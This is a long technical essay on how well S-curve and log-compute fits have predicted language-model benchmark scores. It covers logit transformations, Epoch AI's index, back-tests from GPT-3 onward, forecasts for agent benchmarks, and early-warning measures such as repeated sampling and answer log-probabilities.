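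One comparison on AI data supports him. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 benchmark scores with both a logistic link and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. In cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores left out of it, R-squared was 0.864 for the logistic and 0.868 for the clipped line, and both typically missed by about 10 percentage points. The AIC, another criterion, favoured the logistic. Although the two links were almost tied in cross-validation, their forecasts can differ by five years. If capability rises steadily with log-compute, a clipped line that goes from 1% to 10% in one step needs 4.4 more steps of the same size to reach 50%, or 6.4 years, while a logistic through the same points needs 1.3 years.

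### Why a high R-squared is weak evidence

The middle of an S-curve is nearly straight even without redrawing the axes. For example, if five models evenly spaced in log-compute score 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, their scores lie exactly on a logistic curve, but a straight line also fits them with an R-squared of 99.1%. For the next model at the same spacing, the line predicts a score of 113%, while the logistic curve predicts 96%.

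With few points, even a poor description gets a high R-squared. A straight line fitted to any three rising scores from evenly spaced models has an R-squared of at least 0.75, even if nearly all the improvement comes in the last step. Ho and colleagues warn about small samples in a related comparison, in which they used benchmark results to predict models' time horizons, a measure by the evaluation group METR of how long a task a model can complete. Their combined index, fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon, had an R-squared of 0.85. FrontierMath alone had 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon. Six single benchmarks beat the index on held-out models, each with at most 13 data points. Across the 18 benchmarks with enough data to compare, the median R-squared was 0.62.

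Anyone who had searched those 18 for the best predictor and reported only that one would have made the relationship look much tighter than it was. Searching for the best transformation has the same effect. If a forecaster tries logarithms, square roots, logits and several ceilings, then publishes the straightest graph, the data become a weaker test of the result.

The probabilist William Feller, whom Gündüz and Fokoué quote, made a similar complaint about the "law of logistic growth", which resembles the natural law that Modis believes in. Supporters of the law had fitted logistic curves to human populations, bacterial colonies and railways, and had run statistical tests on the fits. Feller replied that normal, Cauchy and other curves fitted the same material as well or better, so that "most contradictory theoretical models can be supported by the same observational material". Supporters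 had even found that both the height and the weight of plants and animals followed the logistic law, which is impossible. If weight grows as the cube of height and height is logistic, weight reaches its inflection point later than height does, and at 42% of its final value instead of half.

A Cauchy curve makes the danger for forecasters plain. Drawn through 1% and 10%, it reaches 90% with only 1.6 times more compute.

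A straight-line fit can also have a high R-squared even when the slope of the data changes. Ho and colleagues describe their capability estimates as rising linearly over time, yet Epoch AI's index, built with the same method, shows the 2024 speed-up mentioned earlier.

### What would justify a transformation

The axis in the six-point example had one adjustable number for every score, so it could have made any set of rising scores fall on a straight line. The logit with a known floor and ceiling has no adjustable numbers, but a line through six logits has two, its slope and its height, so the scores can depart from the line in four independent ways. If the forecaster also estimates the floor and the ceiling, the scores can depart from it in only two. A straight graph is therefore better evidence when the transformation has few adjustable numbers and the forecaster chose it before seeing the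 scores.

Sharing a transformation across tasks or model families can give the seventh model a position on the axis, which the six-point axis could not. Suppose a forecaster already has large models' scores on twenty other tests and uses them to place each model on the axis. The forecaster can then predict the large models' scores on a new test for which only small models' scores are available.

Ruan and colleagues did something close to this. They placed each model on an axis by its results on standard benchmarks, then relabelled the axis with the compute that a model from Meta's open Llama 2 family would need to match those results. They assumed in advance that the logit of the score on a new task would be linear in their capability measures, fitted the relationship on weaker models and tested it on stronger ones. On four tasks known for sudden improvement, this method predicted the stronger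 models' scores much better than actual training compute did. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024, and when they tested them that September on 20 newly collected models, the predictions were accurate. They kept three capability measures partly because three worked best in most of their experiments, so that choice was less independent of the outcome.

Even this success required the larger models to exist already, because their positions came from their own benchmark results. The method predicts one of a finished model's scores from its other scores. To forecast a model that nobody has trained, the forecaster must first extrapolate its position from compute.

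Nor do all tasks share a transformation, or even have one. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, write the general hope as

f(y) = a g(x) + b

where y is the score, x is the model's loss, f and g are transformations that preserve or reverse order, and a and b are constants. They went back to 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18, or 39%, followed such a line closely. On some of the others, scores fell as models improved, or rose and then fell. No order-preserving relabelling can straighten a curve that turns around. Other tasks showed no trend, too much noise or a sudden breakthrough. A breakthrough that follows a sigmoid could be made straight afterwards with a logit, but that would be no use to someone who needed the forecast beforehand.

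How researchers run the test also matters. Lourie and colleagues examined two studies that had trained models on the same text. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in details such as the number of answer options. A transformation that works in one lab may therefore fail in another.

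A mechanism gives a reason to expect the transformation to continue, but several mechanisms can fit the same early scores. If a model succeeds whenever at least one of many independent attempts does, and attempts grow in proportion to compute, the complementary log-log is the right link. A 1% chance of success with one attempt becomes 9.6% with ten, which almost matches the two scores in the earlier example. If question difficulties follow a bell curve and each model correctly answers every question below its own level, the probit is right. The Gompertz curve follows if every token in a long answer has to be correct. Because all of these mechanisms are plausible, a forecaster can't use plausibility alone to decide which one applies to a particular test.

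The most direct test is to fit the curve to smaller models' scores and predict those of larger models, because this tests extrapolation. Ordinary cross-validation, which Ho and colleagues used, is weaker because it leaves out a tenth of the scores at a time, and most of those fall within the range of the remaining scores.

By these standards, log-compute is a good choice within one model family. It has no adjustable numbers, researchers adopted it before most current benchmarks existed, and the power law relating loss to compute provides a mechanism. It does worse across families, which differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability. This is probably why it did worse than the benchmark-based axis in Ruan and colleagues' tests.

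The case for the logit is weaker. It is simple and conventional, and item response theory gives it a mechanism, but much the same is true of the probit and the Gompertz curve. It also relies on the assumption that a test's questions are spread smoothly over difficulty, and Sun and colleagues found benchmarks with wide gaps in difficulty. Estimating the floor and ceiling from the same early data also adds adjustable parameters to the logit.

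### Do forecasts need a natural unit of capability?

Epoch AI describes its capabilities index as linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The dispute is over whether equal intervals on the index represent equal gains in capability.

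Lewis argues that they don't, because the intervals come from the assumptions of the statistical model. For example, suppose one AI model raises the score on a benchmark from 50% to 60% and a later one raises it from 85% to 95%. The two gains in capability are equal if the link between capability and score is a clipped straight line, but the second is about three times the first if the link is logistic. Both links fitted Ho and colleagues' data about equally well, so we can't tell from those data which is right.

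Ho and colleagues estimate that capability may have risen twice as much between GPT-4 and GPT-5 as between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although many people found the later jump less impressive. They suggest that frequent releases in between made it feel smaller, or that sparse data distorted the estimates for the older models. Lewis thinks there may be nothing to explain, because intervals on the index need not match anyone's idea of capability. He accepts that some scales are worse than others, and that capability is closer to linear in the index than in its 250th power. But he thinks measuring the size of a gain requires a scale that is very nearly right.

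A reader commenting on the essay notes that scientists and engineers instead list the outcomes they care about and the quantities they can measure, build a model that predicts the outcomes from the measurements, and keep checking it. Such a model doesn't need a natural unit. If a forecaster cubes every value on a capability index and adjusts the benchmark curves to match, every AI model's predicted score stays the same. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert index values into expected benchmark scores, and such predictions can be tested regardless of what the index measures.

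The choice of unit matters again when a forecaster extends a trend. Suppose the best score on a test was 27% last year and is 50% now. In logits, the score rose from -1 to 0, and another rise of the same size gives 73% next year. In odds, it rose from 0.37 to 1, and another equal rise gives 62%. Both forecasts extend a straight line through the same two scores. Next year's result can show which forecast was closer, without anyone having to decide whether logits or odds measure capability.

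The answers to some questions do depend on the unit. If next year's score is 73%, progress will have been steady in logits but will have sped up in odds, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether capability is accelerating. Similarly, in Epoch AI's comparison at the launch of the index, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon, so steady growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon.

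Using a natural unit wouldn't make the extrapolation safe, either. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, partly because money already has a meaning outside the test. Another commenter agrees that revenue is a good measure, but notes that if its trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's output in about three years.

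## How well have fits in log-compute predicted the scores of published models?

Forecasters have fitted S-curves to language models' scores since 2020, and their forecasts can now be checked against larger models. Short extrapolations of average scores across many tasks have often been accurate to within about ten points. Forecasts for single tasks have been much less reliable, and most of the successful ones used models whose scores had already begun to rise.

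### Extrapolating from GPT-3

OpenAI reported benchmark scores for eight models of different sizes when it published GPT-3 in 2020. Finnveden (2020) used those scores in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* to project the performance of much larger models. He grouped the benchmarks into 11 categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, and rescaled each one so that random guessing scored 0 and the best possible performance scored 1. He often guessed the maximum, for example by setting it about 5% above human performance where he had a figure for that.

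OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the small ones, so model size was a misleading horizontal axis. Finnveden instead plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss, then used OpenAI's scaling laws to work out how much compute a given loss would take.

He warned that an inflection point can rarely be found in noisy data until many data points lie beyond it, so he didn't try to estimate one. He fitted both a straight line and a sigmoid to most categories. The sigmoid had to run from 0 to 1, so its inflection point was at 0.5. He thought the sigmoids were more likely to be too low than too high, because the trend in scores still looked straight. Near-perfect scores seemed to require at least three orders of magnitude more compute, and he thought five or six would more likely than not be enough.

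The first check came in April 2022, when Google released PaLM, trained with about eight times GPT-3's compute. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022), Finnveden reported that PaLM's average score was right on the trend. Common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension were also on trend. SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was above it, while question answering and two other categories were below. He gave the average little weight because it counted every category equally, regardless of the quality of its benchmarks. He also noted that training methods should have improved in two years, so PaLM should arguably have scored above the old trend.

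Finnveden added Google's PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4 in May 2023. Both were close to the trend on average, but the evidence was weaker. The compute figure for PaLM-2 came from a press leak, and he put it between 3.9 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 operations. GPT-4 had published scores on only four of his more than 20 benchmarks, and it did better than expected on one, worse on two and as expected on the fourth. By then DeepMind had shown with its Chinchilla model that developers could reach the same loss with less compute, so Finnveden had switched to the new scaling laws, which predicted faster progress from the same scores.

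These checks provide little evidence about early prediction. In most categories GPT-3 was already on the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve, so the later models tested forecasts of the curve's upper half. The best test of early prediction would have been ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, because the largest GPT-3 had barely started to improve on it and PaLM then made large gains. But ANLI was the only category Finnveden didn't forecast in 2020.

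### Errors for averages and for single tasks

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, replaced such one-off checks with systematic back-tests on 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. Owen estimated each model's loss from its parameters and training tokens, then converted the loss to "scaled compute", the least compute that could have achieved it. This allowed him to compare models on one axis even when some used a less efficient mix of size and data. He fitted S-curves to the scores of models with less scaled compute and used the curves to predict the scores of models with more.

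Forecasts of average scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU missed by 6 percentage points on average over one tenfold step of compute, and by more when they reached further ahead. An error of 6 points is good if the curve is rising steeply. On the invented curve in the first section, a forecaster who expected no change would miss by 27 points over the tenfold step ending at the midpoint.

The back-tests also forecast scores on a benchmark only after models had made some progress on it. Epoch AI had difficulty predicting far ahead from low-performing models alone, because scores could rise steeply later. The best models of PaLM's generation scored about 70% on MMLU, where the halfway mark between guessing and a perfect score is 62.5%. So most of the held-out models were probably below the inflection point or only just past it. The 6-point error measures how well a forecaster could extend a curve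 that was already rising, up to about its middle.

Studies in which one developer trains every model with the same recipe have similar limits. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger than those in its fits, with an average error below 3 points, but it excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance from the fits. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts useful only when the largest model in the fit used at least about 1% of the target model's compute.

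Epoch AI predicted scores on more than half of the individual BIG-Bench tasks with an error below 10%, but its forecasts for some others were far off, especially for multiple-choice tasks. Some tasks clearly did not follow a sigmoid. The forecasts still did better than a baseline that used each task's average score.

Owen's paper also forecast that, if trends continued, the average score on BIG-Bench would pass 80%, which it treated as human level, at around 6 × 10^25 operations of scaled compute. It gave about a 90% chance of this happening by 5 × 10^26. Even for an average over many tasks, the compute level for 90% confidence was about eight times the central estimate.

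### A correlation of zero

A year before those back-tests, a much simpler analysis suggested that progress on individual tasks was unpredictable. In *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Alyssa Vance asked whether the tasks that improved most between two models would also improve most between the second model and a larger one. She expected they would, because easy tasks should improve quickly at every step and hard ones slowly.

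In one analysis of DeepMind's Gopher models, the gain on each BIG-Bench task from a small model to one with 7 billion parameters had no correlation with the gain from there to the full 280-billion-parameter Gopher. The same was true of the MMLU tasks, and of gains up to Gopher compared with gains from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the R-squared between the gain from 8 to 62 billion parameters and the gain from 62 to 540 billion was 0.04. Another 30 language tasks from the PaLM paper showed the same pattern. Repeating the Gopher analysis with logits, as readers had suggested, also showed no correlation.

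DeepMind trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but used a smaller model and more data. Chinchilla's gain over Gopher came from better use of that compute. No curve in log-compute could have predicted the gain, because the two models are at nearly the same point on that axis.

Commenters also objected that many MMLU tasks have only about 100 questions and that the smaller Gopher models scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the first gain on MMLU therefore came from chance differences between guesses. The writer Gwern added that each comparison used only a few models, so dozens of tasks did not provide dozens of independent tests. Training the same model again would have given different scores.

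Vance replied that noise alone would make the correlation negative. Both gains depend on the middle model's score. If that score is too high by luck, the first gain looks too large and the second too small. Write g1 and g2 for the true gains, and e1, e2 and e3 for independent errors in the three scores, each with variance σ²:

first observed gain = g1 + e2 - e1

second observed gain = g2 + e3 - e2

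covariance of the observed gains = cov(g1, g2) - σ²

If the scores contain nothing but noise, the correlation is -0.5. A reader named Tamay found a negative correlation when trying to predict Gopher's 7-billion-parameter model from the 1-billion one. One commenter pointed out that a correlation of zero allows for some real persistence, because something has to offset the noise. Vance thought the two effects were unlikely to cancel out every time.

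### Steep rises at scattered midpoints

Several commenters proposed another explanation, that each task follows a steep logistic curve but the curves rise at very different amounts of compute. Scores on a task would then usually rise from chance to their ceiling between two neighbouring models, so a large gain in one interval wouldn't lead to a large gain in the next. Gains would persist only on tasks where the middle of three models scored partway between chance and the ceiling.

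A calculation shows how steep the curves have to be. Suppose the midpoints lie evenly across ten tenfold steps of compute, and three models near the middle of that range are one step apart. Every task runs from 0% to 100% with the same steepness, and there is no noise. The correlation between each task's first and second gains is then:

| Steepness per tenfold increase | Increase in compute from 10% to 90% | Correlation of successive gains |
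|---|---|---|
| 2 | 160-fold | 0.58 |
| 4 | 13-fold | 0.26 |
| 10 | 2.8-fold | 0.00 |
| Sudden jump | none | -0.11 |

Perfectly regular curves can therefore produce a correlation of zero. With 60 tasks, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.13, so sudden jumps would produce much the same correlation. When scores are noisy, less steep curves can also produce a correlation of zero. A steepness of 8 is enough if each score has an independent error of 5 points, which is roughly the error on a 100-question test.

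The zero correlation in logits is harder to explain this way. Logits turn logistic curves into straight lines, so if some tasks had steeper curves than others, the tasks with the larger first gain would always have the larger second gain, and the correlation would be 1. One commenter tried to show that clean logistic curves explained all of Vance's results but gave up, partly for this reason. Noise probably accounts for much of the difference, because logits magnify errors near the floor. Vance also corrected only roughly for guessing, by subtracting the lowest score any model earned on any task.

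In this exercise, one gain was a poor guide to the next on the same task, but the tasks may still follow regular curves. Epoch AI later argued that analyses with few models had missed a relationship that appears in a longer series. For early prediction, though, scattered midpoints are as discouraging as random progress would be. If scores on a task rise from 10% to 90% with three times the compute, a forecaster whose models are ten times apart in compute may get no warning.

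### Why averages are easier to extrapolate

The average score over many tasks can rise smoothly even when the score on each task rises steeply. In the next table, 100 invented tasks each have a steepness of 10, with midpoints scattered around 10^23 operations. Task A has its midpoint at 10^22.4 and task B at 10^23.4.

| Training compute | Task A | Task B | Average of all 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
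| 10^21 | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| 10^22 | 2% | 0% | 12% |
| 10^23 | 100% | 2% | 50% |
| 10^24 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

Suppose a forecaster's largest model used 10^22 operations. Scores on about 88 tasks are still near zero. About 38 of these will rise with the next tenfold increase in compute and 50 won't, but it is hard to tell from their current scores which ones will. Even a forecaster who knew these proportions and predicted a score of 43% on every one of these tasks would be off by 49 points on average.

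The average is much easier to predict. Extending the line through the logits of 2% and 12% by one step gives 48%, close to the true 50%. The forecaster needs to know only how many tasks will rise next, not which ones. The tasks that have already risen help to estimate this number, because they show the lower end of the distribution of midpoints.

This method works only once enough tasks have risen. It would have predicted 31% if four tasks instead of two had risen by the time compute reached 10^21 operations, and 65% if only one had. Epoch AI's back-tests show the same dependence on early progress.

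Averaging across tasks also works only if their midpoints differ. If many tasks depend on one skill, such as following instructions, their scores may all rise together when models acquire it, and the average will jump too. A good forecast of the average also doesn't help much in predicting a dangerous capability that only one of the tasks measures.

### Pooling model families

Forecasters can follow a steep rise more closely with more models, but a single family seldom has more than five. Ruan and colleagues therefore pooled families using the shared capability measures described earlier. In their standard test, they fitted the scores of 47 models trained with no more compute than Meta's Llama-2-7B (about 8.4 × 10^22 operations) and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more.

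Ruan and colleagues came closer than the earlier studies to predicting a curve before its inflection point. From models that scored only slightly above chance, they could often forecast where scores would rise sharply on several tasks that other researchers had called unpredictable. The held-out models included some past the steep part of the curve.

Three choices made the problem easier than it would be for a forecaster starting from scratch. The formula fixed the ceiling at 100%, which removed the parameter that early data constrain least. It also used the larger models' own results on other benchmarks, as the previous section explained. And Ruan and colleagues set the cut-off for the arithmetic tasks based on how those curves had turned out. They lowered it to a quarter of the standard compute because many models in the fit already scored nearly 100% with the standard cut-off. But they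 removed GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from the capability measures because it might have given away the answer.

They tried the same approach on AI agents, systems that take many actions in a row to complete a task. They held out GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 on one agent benchmark and GPT-4 on another, and accurately predicted their results from models that scored at least ten points lower. But that is only three scores, and the forecasts relied entirely on results from other benchmarks because nobody outside the two companies knew how much compute the models had used.

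Later work has questioned how much a few shared capabilities can capture. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that skill-specific patterns describe scaling better than a single aggregate law. Kearns compared the method with Kearns's own latent-factor model on 19 held-out tasks. Kearns's model had the lower prediction error on 12 of them, but 19 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 12 heads 18% of the time.

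### The best score at each level of compute

Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, because developers train them differently afterwards. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore estimate the score that 98% of models fall below at each amount of pretraining compute. Their curve is a sigmoid in log-compute, with its floor and ceiling also estimated from the data.

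They divided thousands of models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, then fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The exceptions were MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics problems) and, to a lesser extent, a test of following instructions.

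That measure barely penalizes a curve that is far too high, because the share can't exceed 100% and so can be only 2 points off. Zhang and colleagues also report a loss that grows with the distance between each score and the curve, though it weights points above the curve 49 times as heavily as points below it. The table gives both measures for four ways of drawing the boundary, averaged over the six benchmarks and three test periods.

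| Boundary | Loss on later models (× 0.001) | Average error in the share below the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| One value for all models | 6.23 | 3.6 points |
| Separate value for each band of compute | 5.00 | 2.8 points |
| Flexible rising curve | 4.92 | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 4.93 | 2.2 points |

Taking compute into account cut the loss by about a fifth, but the S-shape added little. The sigmoid's loss was only 1.4% lower than a step function's, even though a step function cannot extrapolate to larger models.

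Zhang and colleagues deliberately avoided such extrapolation by testing each curve only on later models whose compute lay within the range of the fit. The study therefore tests whether a known relationship between compute and scores still holds a few months later, not whether the lower part of a curve can predict the upper part.

Mathematics comes closest to an early-prediction problem, and its curve shifted over time. In a separate statistical model that includes release dates, the best attainable score on MATH Level 5 for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of this may reflect extra compute, since developers now train models of a given size on more text. But a forecaster who fitted the first mathematics scores against model size would have expected a near-perfect score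 to require a much larger model.

### Release date against log-compute

Because better methods shift the curve, release date might predict scores better than compute does. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two on 38 models. They sorted the models by release date into four equal groups and predicted the scores of each group after the first from a fit to all the earlier groups. They used the same six benchmarks as Zhang and colleagues and assumed a ceiling of 100% for each.

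They tried six forecasting methods. Two used a sigmoid to predict benchmark scores directly from log-compute or release date. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converted it to a benchmark score with a sigmoid. That measure was either the main capability score from Ruan and colleagues' method or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one.

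The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, those that scored higher than any model with less compute or an earlier date.

| Intermediate measure | Starting from log-compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Elo rating | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Main capability score | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

Release date did better than log-compute on both two-step routes, but the two performed almost equally in the direct fits. In another test, which covered all models instead of just frontier ones, log-compute predicted benchmark scores better than release date, with an error of 10.2 points against 14.6. This makes sense because developers release small and large models at the same time, so a release date can roughly indicate how good the best new model will be but gives little information about an ordinary one.

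The ranking of the six routes could easily change with more data, because frontier models are few by definition and, as Pimpale and colleagues warn, some of their test windows lasted only two months. Most of the forecasts probably started when scores were well above the floor. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best attainable scores on these benchmarks at 10^24 operations range from 42% to 83%, so the held-out models were probably on both sides of the halfway mark. Neither group reports how accurate its forecasts were for curves that had barely begun to rise.

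### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They started from release dates and used Elo ratings as the intermediate measure, because developers no longer published training compute for most frontier models. The benchmarks were SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems), Cybench (cybersecurity challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning).

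For the first two, they made separate forecasts for a simple agent, which gave the model a few basic tools, and for the best agents anyone had built. At the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with their simple agent and 62% with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agents |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
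| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | 0.73 | none |

On SWE-Bench Verified, the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points higher than the 80.9% that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The same model solved about 74% on the benchmark's own leaderboard for a minimal agent, which can use only a command line. That is 20 points more than the forecast for a simple agent, but the error is only approximate because the forecast's agent and the leaderboard's differed in some respects, including how many steps they allowed.

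With a ceiling of 100%, the inflection point is at 50%, and these two forecasts started on opposite sides of it. The best agents had already passed 50%, so their forecast only had to extend the upper part of the curve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the simple agent was still below 50%, so that forecast had to extend the curve past its midpoint, and its error was about three times as large. One pair of forecasts can't establish a rule, but the mathematics of S-curves would suggest a difference in this direction.

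A change in training methods also contributed to the low forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning models became widespread, and cautioned that their forecasts might be too conservative as a result. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and a trend roughly two to three times as fast. Fits to earlier models could not have predicted this change, whether those models were below or above the inflection point.

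The Cybench forecast is harder to score. Anthropic reported in autumn 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% of the challenges with ten attempts at each. This exceeds the 66% forecast for the best agents, but ten attempts give a higher success rate than one.

The forecasts of when a score would reach a given level had very wide ranges. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-Bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. They expected agents to match the human expert on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Both intervals extend much further after the central date than before it, as forecasts from early data often do.

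The assumed ceiling may explain why the forecast for the best agents was too high even though progress had sped up. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* describes an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-Bench Verified problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. If no model could pass those tests, the ceiling would be about 84%, and a forecast of 87% could not have come true. The true limit is less clear because the audit also found that some of the problems were in models' training data, and a model that has memorized the expected solution can pass even a faulty test.

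## What can a developer measure before a task's score begins to rise?

Most of the successful forecasts in the previous section started from models whose scores had already begun to rise. A developer who wants an earlier warning needs a measure that improves while the score is still at zero or at chance. The main candidates are the success rate over thousands of attempts, the probability a model gives to the correct answer, its score after extra training on the task, and its loss. All of these can reveal progress that an ordinary test misses. But to forecast the score, the developer must also know how the measure relates to it, and developers usually estimate that relationship from models whose scores have already risen.

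### Success rates over thousands of attempts

Suppose a model solves each question on a 100-question test once in 10,000 attempts, on average. With one attempt per question, it has a 99% chance of scoring zero. A model that succeeds ten times as often still has about a 90% chance of scoring zero, so the test will probably show no difference between them. With 1,000 attempts per question, the weaker model will average 10 successes across the test and the stronger one 100. In the table, the success rate grows in proportion to training compute.

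| Training compute | Success rate | Chance of scoring zero with one attempt per question | Expected successes in 100,000 attempts | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 0.01% | 99% | 10 | 32% |
| 10^21 | 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 10% |
| 10^22 | 1% | 37% | 1,000 | 3% |
| 10^23 | 10% | under 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.9% |

A forecaster who has only the two smallest models can plot the logarithm of the success rate against log-compute and extend the line. The extended line gives a success rate of 10% at 10^23 operations, with a standard error of about a factor of two. This is a useful forecast over a hundredfold increase in compute, even though both models would probably score zero on the ordinary test.

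Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called PassUntil in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. It keeps sampling answers until the model has succeeded a fixed number of times, r. The estimated success rate then has a relative error of about 1/√r, however rare success is, but measuring a rarer success takes more attempts. They predicted the coding performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters before training it, with a reported deviation of 0.05%.

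OpenAI had already used success rates to forecast GPT-4's coding ability. As its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, it used HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, and models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It fitted the formula

-average of log(pass rate) = a C^(-b)

where C is training compute, a and b are constants, and the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed. The forecasts were accurate for most levels of difficulty, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* points out that success on an individual problem could fall as models grew, even though the average improved smoothly.

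Zero has no logarithm, so OpenAI could fit this formula only to problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once. It also left the 15 hardest problems out of the forecast. The method therefore gave early forecasts only for problems that small models occasionally solved.

A model can average one success in 10,000 attempts on a 100-question test because it solves every question at that rate, or because it solves one question once in every 100 attempts and never solves the other 99. Growth on that one question could raise the test score to 1% at most, while growth on all the questions could raise it to 100%. A developer can tell these cases apart by checking which questions the model solved. Ten successes would nearly all fall on different questions if the questions were equally hard, but would all fall on the same question in the second case.

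The 2025 study that noted the uneven progress on individual problems, by researchers at Apple, also tested a formula that combines training compute with the number of attempts, k:

log(-log Q) = c0 + c1 log C + c2 log k + c3 log C log k

Here Q is the chance that at least one of k attempts solves a problem, averaged over the problems, and c0 to c3 are constants. The researchers fitted the formula to HumanEval results from models trained with less than 6 × 10^21 operations, using up to 32 attempts. Its predictions for held-out results were off by 2.8 percentage points on average. This suggests that extra attempts and extra training can be modelled together. The result is a weaker test of early prediction, because the larger models already solved about a third of the problems in a single attempt, and the researchers don't report a fit restricted to models that almost never succeeded.

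Repeated sampling requires a very reliable way of checking answers. If the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, random guessing succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, ten times as often as the weakest model in the table. A program that checks code could be similarly misleading if it accepts one wrong solution in 10,000. On four-option questions, guessing succeeds a quarter of the time, so more attempts don't reveal a rare skill.

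Sampling lets a developer measure the start of the rise, but even accurate success rates describe only the early tail of the curve. To predict the rest, a forecaster also needs to know the curve's ceiling and form.

### The probability of the correct answer

A developer can often compute the probability of the correct answer directly from the model, without sampling. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the correct answer gives the chance that the model will write exactly that answer. The logarithm of this product, called the answer's log-probability, can rise long before the model gets any questions right.

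The table shows an answer that is ten tokens long. To keep the arithmetic simple, every token has the same chance of being correct.

| Chance that each token is right | Log-probability of the answer | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | -6.9 | 0.1% |
| 60% | -5.1 | 0.6% |
| 70% | -3.6 | 2.8% |
| 80% | -2.2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | -1.1 | 34.9% |
| 95% | -0.5 | 59.9% |
| 99% | -0.1 | 90.4% |

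As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70%, the share of fully correct answers rises by less than 3 points, while the log-probability moves almost halfway to zero. As that chance rises from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises by 49 points. Someone who saw only that share might conclude that the model had suddenly acquired the skill.

Measuring the probability a model gives to the reference answer works best when the task has one acceptable answer. A programming problem has many correct solutions, so a model can get better at solving it while giving less probability to the reference solution. Repeated sampling with automatic checks works better for such problems. If a model reasons at length before answering, the probability of the final answer also depends on that reasoning, so a developer would have to average over many samples of it.

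### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models perform at chance and larger ones suddenly do much better. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo attribute many such jumps to coarse metrics. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a ten-token answer with nine correct tokens, so steady progress on each token looks like a sudden jump. When they scored the same outputs with metrics that gave partial credit, many of the jumps turned into gradual improvement.

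*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that performance on some tasks, measured by either accuracy or continuous metrics, stayed at chance until the model's loss fell below a threshold. For such tasks, a finer metric would give little warning. A developer could use loss to judge how close a model was to the threshold, but only if the threshold was already known from another model that had crossed it.

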